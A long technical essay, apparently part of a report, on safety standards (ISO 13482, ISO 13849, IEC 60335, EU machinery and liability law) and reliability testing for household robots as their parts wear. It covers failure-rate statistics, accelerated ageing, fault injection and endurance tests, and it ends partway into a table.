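The main international standard for a home robot with an arm is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, has about two pages on hazards due to insufficient durability, compared with about eight on hazards from the robot's motion. Makers therefore have to deal with wear, though the standard gives it little prominence.

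The standard covers robots that owners install and maintain properly, so a maker could argue that it no longer applies if an owner never cleans the camera. But the standard also covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, such as a dirty lens in a house with two dogs. A cautious maker would design for owners who skip maintenance.

The 2014 edition classes domestic animals, along with property, as "safety-related objects". Without agreed injury data, a maker has to justify its own limit for a toddler's chest or a cat's ribs.

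ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft of the second edition, keeps a durability clause, with headings for inherently safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification. For the example robot's wheel brake, safe design might mean thicker pads. A safeguard might be a dock test that lowers the robot's operating level when the brake weakens. As information for users, the service manual might give a date for replacing the pads. The maker could verify these measures by testing whether the robot still stops in time with the thinnest pads the manual allows.

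The draft also refers to standards on salt-spray corrosion, damaged coatings, lithium batteries and sensors that protect people, none of which appear in the 2014 edition's list. An annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance, but it is informative, so a maker doesn't have to follow it.

The scope of ISO's draft revision is limited primarily to human safety and no longer mentions domestic animals. A manufacturer could presumably meet the new edition without checking whether its robot is safe around a sleeping dog.

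The draft leaves cleaning robots and lawn mowers to separate standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A sales page for ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists both among the revision's applications, which contradicts the draft's scope. A robot with several uses is covered if at least one falls within the scope, so a robot vacuum with an arm would still need to meet ISO 13482.

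It is unclear whether the second edition has been published. The final draft entered the approval stage in July 2025, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but no clear record of publication had appeared by early December 2026. The final text may also differ from the 2024 draft, because the committee could revise that draft after voting on it ended in November 2024.

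Neither edition applies to robots made before its publication. Well into the 2030s, a family could therefore still own a robot built to the 2014 edition.

### Performance levels

Both editions of ISO 13482 draw on ISO 13849, a standard for the parts of a control system that keep people safe. ISO 13849 grades each safety function from a (the weakest) to e by its average rate of dangerous failures. The last column of the table applies those rates to 100,000 robots that each work two hours a day for five years.

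| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failures among 100,000 robots in five years |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 3,650 to 36,500 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 1,095 to 3,650 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 365 to 1,095 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 37 to 365 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 4 to 37 |

A dangerous failure doesn't always lead to an injury. A robot with a failed bumper injures someone only if it runs into them, and its camera may prevent that.

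Under ISO 13849, the level a function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the danger. For a serious injury with frequent exposure, the required level is d if people can usually get out of the way and e if they hardly can. A designer who has two alert adults in mind could therefore choose d, but a crawling baby would require e, which allows only a tenth as many failures. The draft revision of ISO 13482 has a clause on judging whether people can avoid harm and an annex of requirements for how reliable each safety function must be.

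The example robot falls far short of either level. Its function for stopping near a person needs both the camera and the wheel brake. With the invented failure rates used earlier, the robot's checks miss 10 dangerous camera failures and 10 dangerous brake failures per million hours. Even if the robot stops safely after every failure it detects, 20 undetected dangerous failures per million hours remain, which puts the function at level a. Level d would require cutting that rate at least 20-fold.

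Designers often reach performance level d by adding a second channel, such as a rangefinder near the floor that can stop the robot by itself. An ISO 13849 assessment also covers how likely a single cause, such as pet hair in a home, is to disable both channels.

A performance level covers failures in the safety function, so a good performance level is little evidence of how well the camera recognises people when it is working as designed. For example, the software could miss a baby whose pyjamas match the rug even though no part has broken. The draft's reference to IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people, may help, but a maker would still have to show that the sensor works on babies.

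### Mission time and parts that wear out

The hourly failure rate in ISO 13849 holds only for a stated period called the mission time, which the standard's simplified method assumes is 20 years. The calculation treats the failure rate as constant throughout that period, which suits many electronic parts but not brake pads.

For parts that wear with use, a designer starts from the number of operations by which 10% of them have failed dangerously. Suppose this number is 200,000 for the example robot's shoulder brake. If the brake engages 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year, it reaches 200,000 operations after about 5.5 years. Until then, it averages about 2 dangerous failures per million hours, counting every hour of the day, but the rate may rise steeply afterwards. The owner therefore has to replace the brake by then, even if the rest of the safety system has a mission time of 20 years.

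How soon the brake reaches its operation limit depends on how the family uses the robot. If the brake engages 300 times a day, it reaches the limit in 1.8 years. A replacement date printed in the manual would be too late for this family and needlessly early for one that uses the robot twice a week. Counting brake operations is better, and the robot could move to a lower operating level at the limit.

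Even a count doesn't account for oil on the pads or heavy pans in the gripper, so it should supplement the brake test. The 200,000 figure also needs supporting evidence, and proving a low failure rate by testing takes a great many hours.

### Appliances and robots that balance

IEC 60335-2-2 covers robot vacuum cleaners, and IEC 60335-2-107 covers robot lawn mowers. Both add to IEC 60335-1, the general safety standard for household appliances. The general standard's clause on endurance tests applies only where the standard for a particular appliance sets such tests. A robot vacuum can therefore pass many electrical and mechanical tests even if no one has tested its bumper with five years' worth of dust in it.

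IEC 60335-1 covers common hazards around the home, but it generally doesn't account for children playing with an appliance, so it is a weak fit for a machine that drives up to a child by itself. The mower standard requires the blades to stop when someone lifts the machine. However, the hedgehog tests suggest that the standard hasn't led makers to build mowers that detect small animals without touching them.

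UL 3300 is a North American safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Intertek treats it as the North American counterpart to ISO 13482. Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* says that many robot safety guidelines are voluntary in the US, though companies have incentives to follow them. A maker might want UL 3300 certification because a retailer or insurer requires it.

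Humanoids raise an extra problem because many fall over when they lose power. ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, but ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out consumer and household robots and cites ISO 13482 as an example of a standard for non-industrial settings.

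The standard for robots that must keep their balance was still a committee draft in June 2026, and *ARC* (2026), a September paper on rules for autonomous robots, cites it as a draft. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may not appear until mid-2028. Prather notes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses the risks of these robots.

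A maker of home humanoids can still use ISO 13482, whose draft revision has a clause on stability control in addition to its clauses on instability. It could also borrow methods from the industrial draft. But that standard is written for robots around trained adults, so passing it would not establish that a humanoid is safe around an infant or pet asleep on the floor.

| Home robot | Main safety standard | Treatment of wear |
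|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | IEC 60335-2-2 | Endurance tests only where the standard sets them |
| Lawn mower | IEC 60335-2-107 | Endurance tests only where the standard sets them |
| Wheeled robot with an arm | ISO 13482 (UL 3300 in North America) | ISO 13482 has a durability clause |
| Humanoid that must balance | ISO 13482, but no dedicated home standard for balance | ISO 13482 has a durability clause |

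ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is meant to set out requirements common to service and industrial robots. It was still a working draft in April 2026 and excludes robots that ISO 13482 already covers, so it may change little for the machines in the table.

### European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires makers to design out or reduce risks over the machine's foreseeable lifetime. Materials must withstand fatigue, ageing, corrosion and abrasion. Where appropriate, the instructions must list the parts that wear and when to replace them. The directive has similar rules, which cover robots sold before that date.

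The maker must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the instructions but results from predictable human behaviour. A three-year-old swinging on the arm is an obvious example. An owner who dismisses a brake warning because the robot still tidies the toys is probably another, so a warning on a phone may not be enough.

The regulation adds rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions and keep that data for a year. An outside body must assess systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform safety functions.

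A robot that keeps retraining its collision detector as its gears wear could easily fall under these rules. It is less clear whether they cover a neural network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. The maker might avoid an outside assessment by keeping machine learning out of the safety function, but then simpler software would have to detect a baby.

If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a robot that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The draft revision of ISO 13482 has annexes that link it to both the old directive and the new regulation.

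The regulation protects domestic animals where appropriate, but the draft standard mainly covers human safety. Meeting the standard may therefore not be enough to show that a robot is safe around a cat.

Some home robots fall outside the regulation because it excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A vacuum robot with Wi-Fi is probably excluded. It is less clear whether a robot that both cleans and carries pans counts as a household appliance. For consumer products, the General Product Safety Regulation fills gaps in the more specific laws and requires makers to consider risks to children and older people.

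In September 2026, the testing company TÜV Rheinland gave the AGIBOT A3 Ultra, a humanoid robot, a certificate under the radio equipment rules and others for electrical, mechanical and functional safety (China Money Network, *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026*, 2026). A buyer should ask which standard each certificate refers to, whether it covers private homes, and how many years of use the safety calculation assumes.

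### Liability and the AI Act

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, and the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. It counts software as a product and can cover defects that arise later from the manufacturer's updates. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

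A worn part isn't automatically a defect. Suppose the example robot hits a child in its sixth year because its brake pads are thin. The parents could argue that people are entitled to expect a robot to stop working near children when its brake is weak. The maker could reply that the manual required new pads in the fifth year. The court might decide the case based on records of the robot's brake tests, and it can presume a defect if the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence. The risk of liability gives makers a reason to detect wear and act on it, but a claim comes only after someone may already have been hurt.

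The EU's AI Act places further duties on high-risk AI, which can include software that performs a safety function in a regulated product. An amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is more likely to apply to a home robot because it covers AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers also negotiated how far the Act should apply directly to machinery, so a maker would have to check the amended text before relying on either date.

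### American and Chinese rules

The US has no general system for approving household robots before sale and appears to have no federal safety standard written specifically for them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous products after they reach the market. A company must notify the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If robots' bumpers jam in thousands of homes after two years, the maker may have to report the problem, which can lead to a recall.

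US federal law requires independent testing of many products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under. A laundry-folding robot isn't one of them, even if it spends all day beside a baby. Injured people can sue under state law, and the rules on defects vary by state. An American maker therefore has more freedom before sale than a European one, but it can still face heavy costs afterwards.

China adopted ISO 13482:2014 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 36530-2018, and bases its appliance standards on the IEC 60335 series. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry released a framework for humanoid robot standards. The framework, which has a part on safety and ethics, organises future standards but doesn't set a force or speed limit for a robot near a child.

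Chinese product law deals with ageing more directly. The Product Quality Law requires products with a limited period of use to carry a production date and either a safe-use period or an expiry date. The right to compensation for a defect normally ends ten years after delivery to the first consumer, but it lasts longer if the stated safe-use period does, so a maker that promises 12 years of safe use can face claims for 12 years. This rewards honest estimates but may also tempt makers to promise the shortest period they can.

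### Lee's criticism of the revision

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that safety depends on the robot and the people together. A robot changes what people do, and their reactions change what the robot senses and does next. Lee argues that this is the hardest problem and that the revision of ISO 13482 avoids it, acknowledging some of the resulting hazards but providing no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them.

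Wear makes this problem worse, although Lee doesn't discuss wear. Suppose a grandmother steps aside whenever a new robot approaches. After two years of it always stopping in time, she stays where she is. The brake then weakens, so the robot needs more room to stop, but she no longer steps aside. A test of the robot alone would measure the longer stopping distance but not the change in her habits.

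The magazine's introduction goes further than Lee in saying that the proposed update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. The 2024 draft doesn't fit that description well. It has clauses on physical contact during human-robot interaction, autonomous decisions, people's awareness of the robot, and mental stress. Most of its hazard clauses include a part on verification, and the normative annex sets reliability requirements for safety functions. ISO's 2020 technical report also offers test methods, though makers don't have to use it.

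Lee's narrower claim is better supported. In the draft, ISO defines a "hazardous speed" or "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, and neither definition contains a number. An "allowed contact" is any contact the manufacturer permits. Two manufacturers could therefore let a robot apply very different forces to the same toddler, and each could defend its choice with a risk assessment. None of the draft's headings refers to how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a robot.

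The complaint about enforcement is less convincing, because enforcement is a job for governments and courts, not for a standard. The EU already requires makers of covered machines to address contact and psychological stress where people and machines share a space. But governments lack an agreed way to check whether a home robot meets that requirement.

Lee also argues that older adults are often the main intended users of care robots but are not systematically included in the groups writing the standard. This affects the standard's numerical limits as well as the fairness of the process. A committee with no members who use walking frames may treat three seconds as plenty of time to get out of a robot's way.

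### The case for flexible standards

Setting a fixed limit requires data, and very little exists for infants. If ISO had guessed a speed limit for robots near one-year-olds in 2014, the limit might have been dangerously high or so low that no robot could do useful work, and manufacturers would have been using it for more than a decade. The adult force limits in ISO 10218-2 show how a limit based on one group can end up being applied to others.

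Robots and homes also differ too much for one rule to suit them all. A 5 kg robot without an arm and a 60 kg humanoid need different protection, and a safe speed in an open living room may be too fast in a narrow hallway. The draft lets a maker depart from its listed measures if a risk assessment supports the change. ISO also publishes guidelines that give extra help to makers with little experience of such assessments.

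Overly strict rules could also backfire. BSI, Britain's national standards body, said the revision aimed for "realistic and type-specific" requirements that draw on past certifications and reflect the limits of the market for robot parts. If no affordable sensor can meet a requirement, makers may ignore a voluntary standard or avoid the countries that enforce it. But the same reasoning could lead a committee to accept the only cheap sensor, even if it is too weak to protect a baby on the floor.

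The argument for flexibility is strong for injury limits but much weaker for test methods. A committee can require every maker to measure force on the same child dummy before it knows how much force a child's chest can take. It could also require makers to repeat the test with a greasy lens and worn brake pads, and to publish the results. Makers could still choose different designs, but parents and regulators could compare them, and the committee would have better data for setting a limit.

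## Testing whether a robot stays safe over its lifetime

A crash test with worn brake pads shows how one robot behaves in one encounter. A maker who promises five safe years also needs to know how often its robots fail dangerously and how that rate changes with age. Dangerous failures should be rare, so measuring their rate takes many hours of operation. The most useful hours come from old robots, but there are none when a new model goes on sale.

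### How long a test without failures must run

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours of testing without one is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be so long that a fleet with a rate of exactly λ would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a failure:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ λ, or about 3 ÷ λ.

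If the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, the most that performance level d allows, the robots must run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that they meet it. A thousand robots working four hours a day would take 750 days. Showing a rate below 0.1 per million hours, the threshold for level e, would take the same fleet more than 20 years.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

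Three million hours is also the minimum. With one dangerous failure during the test, the robots need about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim, and with two they need 6.3 million. Even a fleet that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, takes about 96 failures by Kalra and Paddock's formula. At one failure per million hours, that is about 96 million hours.

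### Why hours on new robots don't answer the question

The formula treats a robot's first hour the same as its ten-thousandth, but real products rarely have a constant failure rate. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual pattern as a "bathtub" curve. The rate falls in the first weeks or months as badly made parts break, stays roughly level for most of the product's life and then climbs as parts wear out.

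Engineers often describe the climb with the Weibull distribution. In the form that ReliaWiki's *The Weibull Distribution* gives, and with failures possible from the first hour, the failure rate at age t is

h(t) = (β ÷ η) × (t ÷ η)^(β−1).

The share of parts that have failed by age t is 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β). The scale η is the age by which about 63% of the parts have failed. As the parts age, their failure rate stays constant if the shape β is 1, falls if β is less than 1 and rises if β is greater than 1.

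Suppose the example robot's wheel brake has a shape of 2 and a scale of 20,000 hours. At 1,000 hours, its failure rate is (2 ÷ 20,000) × (1,000 ÷ 20,000), or 5 per million hours. At 10,000 hours, the rate is 50 per million hours. A robot working four hours a day reaches 1,000 hours after about eight months and 10,000 hours after almost seven years.

The table divides about 3 million hours of testing among different numbers of these brakes.

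| Brakes | Hours each | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 22 |
| 300 | 10,000 | 66 |

With 30,000 brakes, the test takes 25 days and has a 47% chance of recording no failures. If none fail, the maker could announce with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours. This would be true of robots in their first 100 hours, but the rate at 10,000 hours is 50 times the announced limit. A useful report of test hours must therefore include how old the robots were.

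Testing for longer can also reduce the number of parts a maker needs to test. A maker can show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of brakes fail by 10,000 hours if 299 brakes run that long without a failure. If the Weibull shape parameter is 2, running 75 brakes for 20,000 hours without a failure gives the same confidence, because doubling the time quadruples the expected failures. But if the true shape parameter is 1.5, the test with 75 brakes gives only 88% confidence.

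A 20,000-hour test takes well over two years, even if it runs without a pause. Most makers would not delay a product that long, so they try to make the parts age faster.

### Accelerated ageing

The simplest method is to use a part more often. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about ten months, provided the bearing still fails after the same number of loads. The example robot's shoulder brake engages 100 times a day, or 182,500 times in five years. A test rig that engages it every ten seconds would reach that total in 21 days.

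Rubber and foam age even when the robot is parked, so engineers heat them to speed up the chemical reactions. The Arrhenius law estimates how much faster a part ages at a test temperature than in normal use:

acceleration = e^[(E ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Both temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the reaction depends on temperature. According to NIST, E typically ranges from 0.3 or 0.4 to 1.5 electronvolts and is sometimes higher.

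That range makes a large difference to how long a test must run. Suppose an engineer heats bumper foam from 25 to 60°C. If E is 0.5, the foam ages 7.7 times as fast, so simulating five years of ageing takes 236 days. If E is 1.0, it ages about 60 times as fast, and the test takes 31 days. An engineer who assumes 1.0 when the true value is 0.5 would stop the test after a month, believing the foam had aged five years when it had aged only about eight months.

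Engineers commonly use the inverse power law for mechanical loads. ReliaSoft's *Inverse Power Law Relationship* describes it as a model for stresses other than heat. A part's life is proportional to 1 ÷ Sⁿ, where S is the load and n depends on the part. Doubling the load on a gear cuts its life to an eighth if n is 3 and to a sixty-fourth if n is 6. Engineers can estimate n by testing at several loads and plotting life against load on logarithmic scales, which gives a straight line whose steepness is n.

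Circuit boards also warm up and cool down each time the robot works, which slowly cracks their solder. NIST describes a model in which the number of cycles to failure typically falls with the square of the temperature swing and rises with the cube root of how often the cycles occur. If a test chamber doubles the swing and cycles the board eight times as often as a home would, the solder cracks after half as many cycles, in one-sixteenth of the time. An engineer who ignored the effect of frequency would expect it to crack in one thirty-second of the time, and would end the test when the board had aged only half as much as intended.

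### False failures and missed ones

An accelerated test may break a part in a way that would never happen in a home. The gears that stripped within an hour in the *BiPathCPG* overload test may be an example. If a robot never loads its gears that heavily, designing stronger teeth wastes money and may add weight to the arm. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that made a costly effort to remove a failure that only the test's high stress could cause.

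Missing a real failure is more dangerous than reporting a false one. A shoulder brake that stops the arm every ten seconds in a clean laboratory isn't exposed to dog hair or spilled cooking oil. It also stays warm, while a brake in a home may sit cold and damp overnight. The brake could pass all 182,500 stops in the test and still slip in a kitchen after two years.

Heat ages different parts at different rates. A month in the same oven might age bumper foam by five years, a glued lens by eight months and a gear hardly at all. NIST therefore advises engineers to analyse each kind of failure separately. It also suggests checking the Weibull shape parameter, which should stay the same at every stress level if higher stress only speeds up the same failure. If brakes have a shape of 2 at normal load and 5 at double load, the heavier load has probably introduced a different kind of failure.

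Some tests use extreme heat, cold and vibration only to find weak points. Escobar and Meeker warn that using such tests to predict how long a product will last in normal use is very risky, partly because engineers change the design in response to what they find. A parent therefore cannot tell how long a robot's brake will last from a claim that the robot survived extreme testing.

### A lifetime test programme

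A maker could begin by ageing every part that can endanger a bystander. Technicians could wear the brakes with repeated stops, heat the foam, run the gears under load, and coat the lenses with dust and grease. They should then measure the wear instead of assuming it. The example robot slows at only 0.6 m/s² when its wheel brake is worn, so if the aged brake still slows the test robot at 0.95 m/s², the technicians can thin the pads by hand until it slows at 0.6.

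The aged parts then go into complete robots. It is better to test the most worn robot that each operating level permits than an average old one, because some families will own robots in worse condition than average. On the example robot, full service ends when the gap it needs from a crawling baby exceeds 0.75 m. The robot's own estimate of that gap may be too low, so a test robot for full service might need 0.85 m but report 0.75 m.

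The next tests are staged encounters with dummies. The table gives possible pass criteria for the example robot, based on the cautious speed limit of 0.1 m/s near a small child. The limits are provisional, like the injury data behind them.

| Dummy | Encounter | The robot fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | Crawls towards it, or lies partly under a blanket | It drives into the head, hits anything else at over 0.1 m/s or keeps pushing |
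| Toddler | Steps into its path from behind a sofa | It hits the dummy at over 0.1 m/s or knocks it down |
| Older adult | Stands at the sink with a walking frame | It touches the dummy or traps it behind the frame |
| Cat or dog | Sleeps in the hall with its tail or paw near a wheel | It rolls onto any part of the animal or hits it at over 0.1 m/s |

The robot also fails if a pan it drops or its falling arm lands on any dummy. Finishing the chore doesn't affect the result, so a robot that rolls over the cat's tail fails even if it tidies 14 toys. A robot that stops in the hallway and stays there passes, provided it isn't pinning or blocking anyone.

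Testing four dummies at each of the four operating levels that allow movement gives 16 combinations. Running each combination 299 times takes 4,784 encounters, or about 240 hours at three minutes each. If no encounter caused harm, the chance of harm for each combination would be below 1% with 95% confidence, as in the detection trials. But a family's robot might pass near a baby 20 times a day, or 36,500 times in five years, and a 1% rate would then mean 365 harmful encounters.

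The maker should also record how close each encounter came to harm. A robot that always stops 20 cm from the baby and one that always stops 1 cm away both score 299 out of 299, but only the first has a margin if grease on its lens makes it stop slightly later. The encounters should use several robots, rooms and kinds of lighting, since repeating one encounter 299 times shows little about the others. The dummies' clothing should vary too. If engineers train the robot on the same dummies they test it with, it may learn to recognise those dummies rather than the people and pets they represent.

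### Injecting faults and checking the simulation

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see how the robot responds. Technicians can jam the bumper switch, make the force sensor read 20% low or cut power to a motor while the arm is above a dummy. The robot passes if it detects the fault or behaves safely without detecting it.

The timing of a fault can matter as much as the kind of fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier framework that added noise and constant errors to a robot's position signals. The outcome depended heavily on whether the fault occurred while the robot was planning a movement or carrying it out. Tests should therefore cover a bumper jamming before the robot sets off, while it is driving and just as it reaches the baby.

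The ten faults in the earlier danger ranking form 45 pairs. Testing each pair with four dummies at three moments gives 540 cases, too many to repeat hundreds of times on a real robot. A simulator such as *FailBench* can run them all, and technicians can then repeat the worst 20 on the robot.

The engineers should also repeat on the real robot some cases that the simulator rated as safe, because otherwise they would never find a danger that the simulator misses. If the simulated robot stops in 36 cm and the real one takes 45 cm, they have to correct the simulator and run all 540 cases again. If the simulator matches the robot only when its brakes are new, its results are poor evidence of how the robot will behave once they are worn.

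### Learning from robots in homes

Once families have used the robot for a year or two, the maker can buy some back, give the owners replacements and take the returned robots apart. If technicians inspect 59 randomly chosen three-year-old robots and find no weak brakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of robots that age have weak brakes. They can also compare the brake pads from homes with those worn on the test rig. If the home pads are glazed with oil and the laboratory pads are clean and thin, the ageing test needs changing.

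The maker should choose which robots to test at random, because owners are more likely to send in a robot with a dead battery than one with a jammed bumper. It should also include families who have moved house or stopped using the robot, since some may have stopped because it frightened their dog.

Most robots will still be working when the study ends. Leaving them out would make the brakes seem to fail too early, and assuming they never fail would make the brakes seem to last too long. The analysis should instead count each of these robots as having survived to its present age, which NIST calls censored data. Silent faults need similar care because they are found only at inspection. If a bumper worked at the two-year inspection but not at three years, testers know only that it failed at some point in between.

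A maker can also keep a small fleet that has always worked more hours than its customers' robots. Fifty robots each working 12 hours a day would reach 10,000 hours in 2.3 years, while a home robot working four hours a day would take almost seven. The maker would therefore find worn gears and brakes before most families did, but the fleet's rubber and glue would be only 2.3 years old, so it would not show how those materials age over seven years.

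### Endurance tests of real robots

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, describes endurance testing as running all or part of a robot continuously for a long time to see whether its performance holds up. Most published tests are very short compared with a household robot's life. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes and that reliability on one timescale doesn't guarantee reliability on another.

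Figure has run some longer tests. In October 2026, one of its Figure 03 humanoids walked on a treadmill for nine days without a break, covering 348 miles in about 1.2 million steps, according to figures from the company's chief executive reported in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* (Schock, 2026). The company wanted to strain the robot until something failed, but it was still walking when the chief executive published the figures. Schock considers the test evidence that the joints are durable, but not that the robot is fit for everyday life.

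Figure estimates that its previous model took more than 1.2 million steps over 11 months at the BMW factory. The treadmill test fit a similar number into nine days, but walking puts little load on the forearm, the part that failed most often at BMW. Figure describes the hardware failures there as minimal but gives no number, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

In May 2026, three Figure 03 robots sorted packages on a conveyor belt for 200 hours over eight days without a hardware failure, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. Partway through, OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* reported that the company planned to continue until a robot broke down. Even if all three robots worked the whole time, 600 robot-hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above one per 200 hours,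 which is 5,000 times the limit of one per million hours.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. A critic quoted in humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* pointed to packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. Neither is a hardware failure. In a home, the most serious failures are those that endanger someone, such as knocking a pan off a worktop above a baby, and they can happen even when every motor works properly.

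Another humanoid, the AgiBot A2, walked 106 km across China in just over 56 hours in November 2025, according to Guinness World Records' *Humanoid robot stuns passersby as it walks over 100 km across China* (2026). Real streets are a harder test than a treadmill, but one robot's walk gives little information about the next thousand robots.

Tests of single parts are often shorter still. *ORCA* (2025) describes a robot hand that squeezed a soft toy more than 2,200 times in 2.5 hours. A home robot making 200 grasps a day would reach that count in about 11 days. The motors' peak current stayed roughly constant, and the researchers stopped because they thought they had shown enough. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a 24-hour test in which a robot arm costing under $3,500 opened and closed a drawer. In the project's long runs, performance fell after about eight hours of continuous work, which the researchers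 attributed to overheated motors.

| Test | Robot and task | Amount | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schock | Figure 03 on a treadmill | 9 days, 1.2 million steps | Still walking |
| heise online | Three Figure 03s sorting packages | 200 hours | No hardware failures |
| Figure | Figure 02 loading metal parts | Over 1,250 hours | Forearm failed most often |
| Guinness World Records | AgiBot A2 walking on streets | 56 hours, 106 km | Finished the journey |
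| *ORCA* | Hand squeezing a soft toy | 2.5 hours, over 2,200 grasps | No failures |
| *AutoEval* | Arm moving a drawer | 24 hours | Worse after about 8 hours |

The table includes no stopping distances or contact forces, so readers can't tell from it whether the robots became more dangerous. Continuous running also leaves out the cold starts of a robot that spends 20 hours a day on its dock. It may also add problems of its own, such as overheated motors, which recover overnight, unlike worn ones.

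Fleet records are more informative when they include failures. But the five failures among the Renault factory robots still leave a wide 95% confidence interval for the expected number, from about 1.6 to 11.7. NIST explains that precision depends mainly on the number of failures, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. A more reliable robot fails less often in tests, so its maker has a harder time proving that it is reliable.

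Fleet records should also list repairs and human help, as *Physical AI* recommends for evaluations of long-term performance. If a robot works for five years with its brake replaced every year, that doesn't show how a robot would perform without servicing.

### What standards ask for

ANSI (1992), the nearest standard for the reliability of whole robots, set minimum tests for deciding whether a newly built or rebuilt industrial robot is ready for service. The tests can reveal early failures, the first part of the bathtub curve, such as those caused by a badly fitted gear. They then verify performance, but they don't cover the wear that develops over years of use.

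IEC 60335-1 leaves endurance tests to the standards for particular appliances, so a robot vacuum might go on sale with less endurance testing than Figure gave one humanoid on a treadmill. Appliance endurance tests generally check the machine itself, while the programme above checks how an aged machine affects the people and animals around it. A standard could combine the two by requiring testers to repeat the staged encounters after the endurance test.

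### Whether a software update voids the evidence

Suppose the maker updates the robots every month. A thousand robots working four hours a day accumulate 120,000 hours between updates. If only hours on the current version count, a month without failures shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 25 per million hours, which is no better than performance level a. To reach 3 million hours within the month, the maker would need 25,000 robots.

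Some of the earlier evidence still applies after a software update, because the same braking wears the pads equally whatever software is running. But an update can change how the robot uses its brakes. If it raises the cruising speed from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s, the brakes must absorb 44% more energy at every stop. The pads then wear faster, and the old ageing test overestimates their life.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on an engineering mailing list, points out that all past evidence is certain to remain relevant only if nothing changes. It recommends checking whether a safety claim would hold even if nothing had changed. If 3 million hours would be too few without any updates, there is no need to settle whether an update has made some of those hours irrelevant.

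The maker can list what each piece of evidence depends on, such as the vision software, the top speed or the heaviest load. If an update changes one of these, the evidence that depends on it is invalid until someone repeats the test. A new vision network would require new tests with the baby dummy and a greasy lens, while a new voice would require very little retesting. Engineers can also quickly run the new vision software on recordings from worn robots, but a recording can't show how a toddler would react if the updated robot took a different path.

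Retesting a robot after a software update is much easier if its safety functions are separate. If a small program handles emergency stops and the update doesn't change it, most of the existing evidence about stopping still applies. The maker must also check that the new planner doesn't bring the robot close to people more often, since the robot would then need the stop function more.

### Combining weak evidence in a safety case

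A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "the risk that this robot will seriously injure an infant, frail person or pet in its first 6,000 hours is below the stated limit". The maker breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the robot can detect a baby or stop with worn brake pads, and attaches evidence to each.

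| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
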